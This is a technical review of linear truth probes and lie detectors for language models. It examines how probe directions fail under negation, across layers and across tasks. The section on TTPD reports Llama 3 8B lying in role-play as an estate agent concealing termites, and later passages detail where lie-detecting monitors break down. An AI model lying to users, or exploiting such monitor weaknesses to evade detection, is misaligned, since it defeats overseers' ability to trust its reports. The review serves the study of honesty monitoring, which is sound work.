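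About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing gives 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the training data as well as truth does, including "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated statement false and also score about 50%. Five of the six results from the first experiment are below 50%, which suggests that the probes partly tracked a property that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

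The second experiment helped only a little, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. The training data for the test on scientific facts contained about 16,000 affirmative statements from seven datasets and 550 negated statements about companies, so only about 3% of it was negated. The experiment shows that a few negations on another topic are not enough, but it doesn't show what a balanced dataset would do. They expected more negations to produce better probes, but doubted that labelled data could ever rule out all the rival properties, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. A property such as "true and easily verified online" would then match the label throughout the training data.

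Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS, which uses no labels, on pairs of a statement and its negation. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the CCS formula. They had subtracted each group's average activation to prevent this. That may have failed because the probe had a hidden layer, since subtracting averages hides a feature only from linear probes.

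### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark considered some of these statements too confusing for a study of how models represent truth. They used simpler ones and made negated versions of two of their datasets, on cities and Spanish vocabulary. They also compiled 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another, and 1,980 that one number is smaller.

In layer 12 of Llama 2 13B, true and false city statements separate along one axis, and true and false negated statements separate along a roughly perpendicular axis. The two sets of number comparisons separate in opposite directions in Llama 2 13B, but in the same direction in the larger Llama 2 70B.

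Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, one that correlates with truth in both datasets and one that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. If the activations vary much more along the first feature, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If the second dominates, they separate in opposite directions, and if both are strong, the two directions lie at an angle in between. Their example of the second feature is close association, such as that between "Paris" and "France", which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Text probability behaves similarly, correlating with truth at 0.85 for the city statements and at −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

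Training on both a dataset and its opposite should therefore stop a probe from relying on the second feature. When Marks and Tegmark added the negated city statements, average accuracy on the other datasets rose, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes may only have learned to handle the word "not". Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" comparisons also raised average accuracy, and this is better evidence because the number comparisons contain no "not" and look nothing like most of the test statements. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified more than 95% of the affirmative vocabulary statements correctly, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used.

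One exception was the difference-of-means probe for Llama 2 70B, which did poorly when trained on the city statements and their negations. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. They also tested whether adding a probe's direction makes Llama 2 13B treat false vocabulary statements as true, with mixed results. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised the difference-of-means direction's score from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, although the probes became more accurate on the same vocabulary statements. More varied data can thus improve a probe's classifications without bringing its direction closer to one that the model uses.

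### One direction for truth and one that flips

These experiments left open whether a model has a single truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler examined this in *Truth is Universal*. They took affirmative statements on six topics, wrote or collected a negated version of each, and recorded the activation at the final token in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $p$, the polarity, be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Bürger and his colleagues approximate the activation of a statement from dataset $i$ as

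$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation of that dataset. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. They estimated both vectors by least squares, which minimises the squared distance between the approximation and the actual activations.

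For affirmative statements, $p = 1$ and the activation is $\mu_i + \tau(t_G + t_P)$. The averages of the true and false statements then differ along $t_A = t_G + t_P$, and nothing in the data separates the two parts of this sum. For negated statements, $p = -1$ and the activation is $\mu_i + \tau(t_G - t_P)$. If we subtract $\mu_i$ and score a negated statement along the direction learned from affirmative ones, the result is

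$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)^T(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The probe works on negations if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If they are equally long, the score carries no information about truth, and if $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negations above true ones. This is the calculation from the previous section with polarity in place of the speaker's name, since $\tau p$ is the XOR of truth and negation.

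If a share $q$ of the true statements and the same share of the false ones contain "not", half the difference between the class averages is

$$t_G + (1 - 2q)\,t_P.$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $q$ is one half and $t_P$ disappears. With 3% negations, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment on scientific facts, about 93% of it remains, although their neural network may have made better use of the few negations than a difference of means would. The least-squares fit does not depend on the shares in this way because it uses the polarity labels. The affirmative statements determine $t_G + t_P$, the negated ones determine $t_G - t_P$, and $t_G$ is half the sum of the two. A researcher who knows which feature to vary can therefore use unbalanced data if there are enough examples of each kind for a good estimate.

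When Bürger and his colleagues held out one topic at a time, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of $t_P$ was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

In most of these datasets, the product $\tau p$ indicates whether the two terms in a statement, such as a city and a country, are closely associated, which is the feature Marks and Tegmark proposed. It is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both if we replace France with Germany. The model's basic features may then be association and negation, with truth as their XOR. A model that first retrieves where Paris is and only later processes the "not" would have $t_P$ in its earlier layers and $t_G$ in its later ones.

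### Statement forms that were absent from training

The equation would be of limited use if each new grammatical form required another direction, so *Truth is Universal* also tests conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …"), disjunctions ("either … or …") and German translations. To isolate truth-related variation, Bürger and his colleagues subtracted each dataset's average activation, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. For affirmative and negated statements, two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance, compared with only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. These components matched $t_G$ and $t_P$ almost exactly. When the new forms were included, there were still only two significant components.

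A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities also worked on affirmative scientific facts but failed on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data corrected this. It also improved the separation of true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, even though the training data contained neither. When Bürger and his colleagues then added those too, the separation improved only marginally, so most of the gain on these forms had come from varying negation.

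They used this result to build a classifier called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". It scores a statement along $t_G$ and along a second direction that detects negation, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. A logistic regression then combines the two scores. They trained all the probes they compared on the same balanced data, and the table gives each probe's accuracy on two kinds of new material.

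| Classifier | Topics held out of training | False answers in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means, with a fitted threshold | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

In the role-play test, Llama 3 8B played characters such as an estate agent selling a house. The house had hidden termites in one version of the scenario and no pests in the other. The model lied in most of the scenarios that gave it a reason to. Bürger sorted the replies by hand, and the test used 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The simple difference of means comes close to TTPD in both columns, so balanced data probably contributed more than the special treatment of polarity. Logistic regression used the same data but did much worse on the lies, and its accuracy on them varied widely between training runs. The problem was the direction it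 learned, which had an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with nearly 1 for $t_G$.

A probe might have detected the incentive to lie instead of the lie. Only six clear cases in which the model answered honestly despite an incentive to lie can help rule this out. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average over repeated training runs, but six replies are too few to be conclusive.

Most of TTPD's remaining errors on the lies came from the threshold. The same happened with the city statements when they were the held-out topic. TTPD misclassified about 200 of them, all false statements that it labeled true, even though $t_G$ ranked every true statement above every false one. Varying negation in training had produced a direction that transferred to the new topic, but the threshold did not transfer.

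On number comparisons, another new form, TTPD classified 98% of the "larger than" statements and 99% of the "smaller than" statements correctly, compared with 90% and 92% for logistic regression. True and false comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. This fits the reading of $t_P$ as association, since no two numbers belong together the way Paris and France do.

### Is the general direction itself a mixture?

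By construction, $t_G$ is the part of the truth signal that does not change with polarity, but it may still change with something else, such as language. Suppose the activations also contain a component $\tau \ell\, t_L$, where $\ell$ is 1 for English statements and −1 for statements in another language, and let $t_0$ be the part of the signal that depends on neither language nor polarity. If all the training data is in English, $\ell$ is constant, so the fit cannot separate $t_0$ from $t_L$ and returns $t_0 + t_L$ as the general direction. On the other language the signal becomes $t_0 - t_L$, and the probe weakens or reverses, as an affirmative-only probe does on negations. Adding that language to the training data would split $t_G$ into $t_0$ and $t_L$, in the way that adding negations split $t_A$.

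*Truth is Universal* tests this objection directly for German. TTPD's training data contained no German, yet its accuracy on German statements was only a few percentage points lower than on their English counterparts. In this model, any component that flips between English and German must therefore be small compared with the rest of $t_G$. The test didn't cover other features that were the same in all the training statements, which were short claims about well-known facts, with no preceding conversation and no character making the claim.

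Some evidence suggests that there are components beyond $t_G$ and $t_P$. When Bürger and his colleagues removed both from the activations and trained new directions on what was left, they could still separate true and false city statements, but a direction learned from cities and their negations no longer worked on other topics. This suggests that some features correlate with truth within a single topic, which is why the training data contains equally many statements from each topic. When they also added conjunctions to the training data, the new direction did transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. So these forms share some truth-related structure outside the span of $t_G$ and $t_P$, although it made little difference to accuracy. They claim only that the truth-related space has at least two dimensions, and they expect that more varied statements may reveal others.

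Their role-play test did not vary whether the character's beliefs were true. The estate agent knows about the termites and lies about them, so the reply is false both in fact and from the agent's point of view. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, (2026) separated the two by giving three models personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses, had people review them, and ran eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. The researchers call for training data that separates truth from such confounding concepts, as the negated statements separated it from polarity.

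No finite set of tests can show that $t_G$ is free of such mixtures. Each test it passes rules out one candidate. The method returns the average effect of truth over whatever variation the training data contains.

### From reversed to correct within one model

*Truth is Universal* presents results from one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the probes on the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on unseen affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. The probes in the middle layers classified negations well, although they had seen none in training either.

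The lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ explain this change. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction accounts for. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38% and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16, $t_G$ accounts for more than $t_P$, whose share is falling. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above. We can then also calculate the cosine of the angle between the affirmative axis $t_G + t_P$ and the negated axis $t_G - t_P$:

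$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}.$$

At layer 7 this is $(0.10 - 0.38)/0.48 \approx -0.58$, an angle of about 126 degrees. At layer 12 it is 0, a right angle.

| Relative length | Angle between the two axes | Affirmative-only probe on negations | Layers of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_P$ longer | More than 90° | Reversed ranking | 4 to 10 |
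| Equal | 90° | Close to guessing | About 12 |
| $t_G$ longer | Less than 90° | Correct ranking | Middle layers onwards |

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B. The axes for city statements and for their negations point in opposite directions in early layers, are at right angles around layer 12, and line up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model first computes something like association and then a more abstract feature.

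Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional space is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed in the very similar Llama 3 8B, lies in the middle of the transition. This may be because they chose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each group. If we calculate this ratio separately for affirmative and negated statements, separation along $t_P$ counts as much as separation along $t_G$, so the ratio can peak where both are strong.

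Poulis and colleagues tested negation only on statements about cities, in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, so using a late layer doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. They used messier statements, an older model and a nonlinear probe, and we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

### Whether the model is at fault

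Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negations comes mainly from the language model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe, including a neural network, on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements, so training and testing required the same knowledge. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

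| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well. Bao and colleagues infer that such models represent truth in the same way with and without a negation, and that simple probes can find this representation. They left TTPD out of their main comparison partly for this reason, since separating the affirmative and general directions brings little benefit if the two coincide in a capable model. They also found that TTPD behaved much like the difference-of-means probe on a question-answering dataset.

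The success criterion is lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite being nearly useless. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of capability from the effect of layer. Bao and colleagues used the same variance ratio to choose one layer per model, which gave layer 12 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version. Those layers are at or near the transition that Poulis and colleagues found, so the two failures out of six might disappear a few layers later. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary. The failure on that model could mean that it has no direction shared by both kinds of statement, or that layer 12 was the wrong layer to test.

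A real effect of capability is still plausible. The number comparisons separate in opposite directions in Llama 2 13B and in the same direction in Llama 2 70B, which also suggests such an effect. But the evidence from Bao and colleagues covers eight models from one family, none larger than 70 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far more capable. If the trend continues, negation would cause little trouble for probes trained on those models, but these experiments can't confirm that.

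### What more varied data can still repair

How much negated training data helps depends on the layer. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it probably helps a linear probe little, because balancing the data removes $t_P$ and leaves the probe to rely on a weak $t_G$. If $t_G$ were absent, no linear probe could classify both kinds of statement, since a probe that ranks true affirmative statements above false ones would rank negated statements the other way round. Negated data helps most around layer 12, where a probe trained only on affirmative statements performs close to chance on negations. The general direction that Bürger and his colleagues found at that layer of Llama 3 8B has an AUROC of 0.98 on both kinds of statement together. A few layers later, a probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities already classifies their negations well.

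A researcher who knows this can choose a later layer instead of collecting negated statements for training. But finding that layer also requires negated statements, because accuracy on affirmative ones is almost perfect from layer 4 onwards and does not reveal the reversal. A modest number of labelled negations would be enough for this test; Poulis and colleagues used fewer than 500.

Choosing a layer also works only for a feature the researcher has thought of, and a layer that suits one feature may not suit another. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes can detect the truth of simple factual statements from early layers, but the correctness of arithmetic only from much later layers. Poulis and colleagues found no single layer that was best for all their tasks.

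## One dataset against forty: probes trained on many kinds of task

Adding negated statements to the training data fixes a known fault. But datasets also differ in topic, format, answer length, the reasoning they require, and other ways that nobody has fully listed. Instead of varying these features one at a time, a researcher can train a probe on many datasets at once and hope that truth is the only feature they share.

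In 2023 it was unclear whether this could work. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports that hallucination probes trained on two tasks did not transfer to a third. The probes might have learned features specific to their training tasks, in which case training on many tasks could help, or there might have been no consistent signal to find. Liu and colleagues ran the first large test. Like nearly all the probes in this section, theirs learned whether an answer is correct, not whether a model is lying.

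### Forty-one datasets for training, eight for testing

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 tasks, where a task is a group of similar datasets. They counted the six topics of Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences as six datasets. They used 14 tasks (41 datasets) for training, including fact checking, reading comprehension, sentiment classification and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used the other three tasks (eight datasets) for testing: short answers to factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

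Each example is a text that ends in a correct or incorrect answer not written by the model under study. When a dataset included wrong options, Liu and colleagues picked one at random. For most of the other datasets, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer. The label covers more than factual truth, since in some datasets the correct answer is the one that names the sentiment of a film review.

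Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 attention heads, each of which outputs 128 numbers per token. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each head, using data from all the training datasets. For each dataset, they picked the one or two heads with the highest accuracy on separate validation examples, then joined the selected heads' outputs into one vector. With one head per dataset, this vector has at most 5,248 entries. They fitted the final probe to this vector, using either logistic regression or a difference of means. In a side comparison, probes on attention heads beat probes on the residual stream by at least 3 percentage points.

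They tested on the same eight datasets in three settings:

- **Cross-task:** the training data contains only the 14 training tasks.
- **Cross-domain:** it also contains the other datasets from the test task, for example one set of news summaries when the probe is tested on the other.
- **In-domain:** it also contains examples from the test dataset itself.

Three other methods serve as comparisons for the probes. In self-evaluation, the model is asked whether an answer is correct. The probability method classifies an answer as correct if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Fine-tuning uses the probes' training data to adjust all the model's weights so that it judges answers better.

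### How good is 70%?

| Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Probe, difference of means | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Self-evaluation | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| Answer probability | 60.9% | 62.6% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

When Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA alone, the logistic-regression probe averaged 54.4% on these eight datasets and the difference-of-means probe averaged 50.7%. Training on 41 datasets instead added 15 to 20 points, without any examples from the test tasks.

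How much the direction improved is less clear, because Liu and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC. The difference-of-means probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 49.6% and 53.1% on every test dataset, but this could mean either that the direction was useless or only that the threshold was misplaced. So some of the gain from diverse training may come from a better threshold.

An accuracy of 70% means three errors in ten answers, too many for a monitor used on its own. In-domain training raises the accuracy of logistic regression by another 10 points, but more than half of this increase comes from the two summary datasets. On one of them, XSum, accuracy rises from 64.0% to 90.2%. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, while the true ones came with the dataset, so a probe trained on such pairs may partly detect who wrote the summary. On the other six datasets, accuracy rises by about 6 points,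 from 68.2% to 74.4%. The in-domain accuracy of 79% therefore probably overestimates what a linear probe could achieve by detecting truth.

Recognising GPT-4's writing cannot alone explain the cross-task result, although GPT-4 also wrote false answers for several training datasets. The logistic-regression probe averaged 70.0% on the four test datasets with false answers by GPT-4 and 68.5% on the four with ready-made wrong options, where a probe that only recognised GPT-4's writing would have failed. Overlap between training and test data does not explain the result either. The training tasks include versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, in which GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into full sentences, but leaving both datasets out of the test average does not lower it.

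Much of the probes' remaining error seems to come from how the original model represents the answers, not from the choice of direction. When Liu and colleagues applied the original probes, unchanged, to the activations of the fine-tuned model, accuracy rose to about 75%, close to the fine-tuned model's own 78%. Fine-tuning had made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate along directions that the probes had already found. Some of the error must also come from missing knowledge, because a model with 7 billion parameters doesn't contain the answer to every question.

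The difference-of-means probe did better on two other models, scoring 77.1% on Mistral-7B and 73.9% on Llama 2 13B Chat. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the common direction becomes clearer in more advanced models, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The probe beat the best simpler method by 13 points in Mistral-7B, but in Llama 2 13B Chat it was only 1 point better than asking the model itself (self-evaluation).

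Training on additional related data did not always help. Adding the other set of news summaries to the training data lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on XSum from 78.7% to 58.2%, and the difference-of-means probe's from 75.8% to 67.7%. Both presumably learned something about the added summaries that did not hold for XSum.

### More tasks or more examples

Training on more tasks usually also means training on more examples, so Liu and colleagues varied the two separately. As they increased the number of training tasks to 14, average cross-task accuracy generally rose. Fine-tuning did worse than the probes with a single task, and much better with many tasks. They then used only 10 examples from each of the 41 datasets (410 in total), and the probes did about as well as with up to 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total). Choosing the attention heads still took 100 validation examples per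 dataset, so the whole procedure needed more than 10 labels per dataset.

A small calculation shows how variety can matter so much more than quantity. Suppose that the average activations of correct and incorrect answers in dataset $k$ are $t_0 + u_k$ and $-(t_0 + u_k)$. The vector $t_0$ is common to all datasets, and $u_k$ separates correct from incorrect answers only in dataset $k$. A difference-of-means probe trained on $K$ datasets of equal size finds

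$$\theta = t_0 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k + e,$$

where $e$ is the sampling error. More examples make $e$ smaller but leave the $u_k$ as they are. More datasets also shrink the average of the $u_k$, provided that these point in unrelated directions.

Let $t_0$ have length 1 and each $u_k$ length 2, all at right angles to each other, and let the activations contain noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions. With $N$ training examples in total, the squared length of $e$ is about $100/N$, and accuracy on a new dataset is about

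$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/K + 100/N}}\right).$$

| Training data | Total examples | Accuracy on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 800 examples | 800 | 67% |
| 1 dataset, 32,800 examples | 32,800 | 67% |
| 6 datasets, 800 examples each | 4,800 | 78% |
| 41 datasets, 10 examples each | 410 | 81% |
| 41 datasets, 800 examples each | 32,800 | 83% |

A probe trained on the new dataset would reach 99%, because it could also use that dataset's own $u$. Even unlimited datasets and examples would not close this gap, because without training on the new dataset the probe can rely only on $t_0$, which gives 84%. I chose these numbers for illustration, but the pattern resembles what Liu and colleagues found, with a large gain from more datasets, little from more examples, and accuracy still below that of in-domain training.

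### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They studied Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA test general knowledge, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, BioASQ contains biology questions, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic word problems. The models wrote their own answers, and a language model judged these against the reference answers. The researchers then used logistic-regression probes to predict whether each answer was correct, based on the activations at the end of the answer.

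Most probes lost much of their performance on other tasks, but those trained on the three general-knowledge datasets transferred to one another's data. The biology and arithmetic probes transferred poorly. Azizian and colleagues compared the probe directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen, most pairs were below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair was above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59.

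They also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most of the 3,584 weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the probes use different information. If several entries of the activation contain the same information, a sparse probe needs only some of them, so two probes can use different ones.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, whichever task they held out. A more complex probe, which selects among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports macro F1 scores of 56% to 74% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier after training on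 three datasets and testing on a fourth. Macro F1 is the average over both classes of a score that combines precision and recall.

Failed transfer also makes it hard to choose a safe threshold. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. The default threshold accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold on calibration data and guarantees the limit if new data resembles the calibration data, lowered the average to 25%, but the worst fifth still reached at least 47%. A stricter version, designed for several tasks, lowered these figures to 9% and 23%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% at the default threshold.

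*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) had already found similar limits with ten datasets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its probes read the activation at the token that completes the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the output. Reading the answer token made the probes more accurate within a task but did not help them generalize across tasks.

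Orgad and colleagues reported the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so no value could fall below 0.5 and a fully reversed probe counted as a success. Most of their probes scored above 0.5 on other datasets, but those values alone don't show that the probes transferred. They also compared the probes with a method that needs no training and uses the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. Probes from other datasets rarely beat this method, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. They concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness, and suggested diverse training data as one way to improve transfer.

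The comparison shows that a transferred probe is often not worth the effort. A common direction could still exist, because the model computes its output scores from the same activations the probe reads, and a general signal of truth could influence both the probe and the scores.

### Does failed transfer rule out a common direction?

Azizian and colleagues describe the directions for different tasks as irreconcilable. In the calculation above, however, datasets share a common direction even though the directions for any two have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 and a probe trained on one reaches just 67% on another. The average over 41 datasets has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with that common direction. We would therefore expect poor transfer between two datasets whether there is no $t_0$ or a $t_0$ weaker than the $u_k$. Adding more training datasets would distinguish these cases, because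 without a $t_0$ accuracy on an unrelated dataset would stay at 50%.

Two further tests by Azizian and colleagues have the same problem. In one, they limited the probe for a task to weighted sums of the probes from the six other tasks. It did worse than an unrestricted probe, so they inferred that the direction for the task lies outside the space that the others span. But in the calculation, the best weighted sum of six directions gives 78% and an unrestricted probe gives 99%, even though all seven datasets share $t_0$. The best direction for a task can therefore lie outside that space even when a useful one lies within it.

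In the other test, the sum of the separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But directions that point the same way would reinforce each other, and only opposed ones would cancel. A summed or joint probe can also succeed on its training tasks by combining unrelated directions, so the informative result is its performance on a task left out of training.

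Cosine similarity has a weakness of its own, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out. It counts every direction equally, but activations vary mostly along a small number of them, and differences between two probes along the rest hardly affect their scores. They propose a version that weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

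$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, the probes $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.1. If the test data has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the other two, the weighted version is 0.92.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets, and the ordinary one for 56%. The weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its close relation to transfer is not surprising. It also requires a probe trained on the test task, so it can explain a failure but cannot predict one on a task without labels. Still, the result undermines conclusions based on low cosine similarity alone. *Correctness Is a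 Direction* (2026) reports cosine similarities no higher than 0.31 between directions for factual reasoning, biology and common misconceptions in five models, yet the direction from one task helped on some of the other tasks and did harm on others.

Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on several kinds of truth and lying together, and it worked on all of them even though transfer between some pairs was poor. They conclude that both general and task-specific directions exist. This conclusion fits the evidence from both sides of the debate, which have partly studied different questions. Liu and colleagues found that diverse training beats training on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues found that it does not match training on the target task. These findings are compatible, and the results of Liu and colleagues show both.

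### Answers the model read and answers it wrote

The studies also differ in where the wrong answers came from. Liu and colleagues gave the model false answers written by GPT-4 or taken from a list of options, and the model could have identified many of them as false. Azizian and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. When a model writes a wrong answer, it may well represent that answer as true. If so, a probe for what the model represents as true would fail on these examples, and a successful probe would have to detect something else, such as uncertainty. Uncertainty in recalling a name may look quite different in the activations from uncertainty in calculating a sum.

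Some evidence supports this explanation. The output scores that Orgad and colleagues found hard to beat measure the model's confidence. *TriLens* (2026) uses a related measure, which decodes the activation at each layer into a next-token prediction and records how uncertain that prediction is. In transfers between four benchmarks, it had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 on the benchmark used for training. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads the activations directly, fell from 0.78 to 0.68.

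Results also sometimes look better on statements that researchers supply. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-operation equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, it averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negations and conjunctions. Azizian and colleagues tested the same model and found arithmetic isolated from factual recall, but their probes classified the model's own solutions to word problems.

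This explanation is incomplete. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, even though the model rarely gave the correct answer by itself. So the model's activations sometimes distinguish its mistakes from correct answers. Transfer can also fail on statements the model is given rather than answers it generates. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, and on similar claims about five cities it had an AUROC of only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction.

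No study has yet trained probes on 41 datasets of a model's own answers. Such a study would separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of the number of datasets. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks, which may have been too few.

### Which differences between datasets matter

In the experiments on negation, researchers changed one word and could attribute the result to it. A new dataset changes the topic, the length of the text, the prompt template, the form of the answer, the source of the false answers and the knowledge required, all at once. Liu and colleagues used a single template for each dataset, so even the effect of the template can't be separated from the effect of the content. Their results show that variety helped, but not which datasets to choose if a researcher can use only five.

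Another possibility is that more tasks help without revealing a common direction, because each addition raises the chance that some training task resembles the test task. Two of the three test tasks closely resemble training tasks. Sentence completion presents a list of options, as several training datasets do, and Liu and colleagues describe one training dataset, HotpotQA, as close in format to the short factual questions. News summaries have no obvious counterpart in the training data, but the probes still averaged 72% to 74% on them in the cross-task setting, slightly above the overall figure, so resemblance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

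A more informative experiment would change one property while holding the questions fixed. Liu and colleagues had two versions each of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which ask the same kinds of question but differ in answer length. Training probes on short answers, on long answers and on an equal-sized mixture, then testing them on other tasks, would show how much varying the answer length helps. Similar comparisons could vary the template or the source of the false answers. They would take more work than adding another dataset but could show which kinds of variety are worth collecting.

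Adding datasets also doesn't help with features that all of them share. The 41 training datasets are all in English, each text ends with the answer, and no character or incentive gives the model a reason to lie. Like the general direction $t_G$ in the previous section, $t_0$ may therefore include components that reverse when one of these conditions changes.

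## Pirate, poet, robot: a change of writing style

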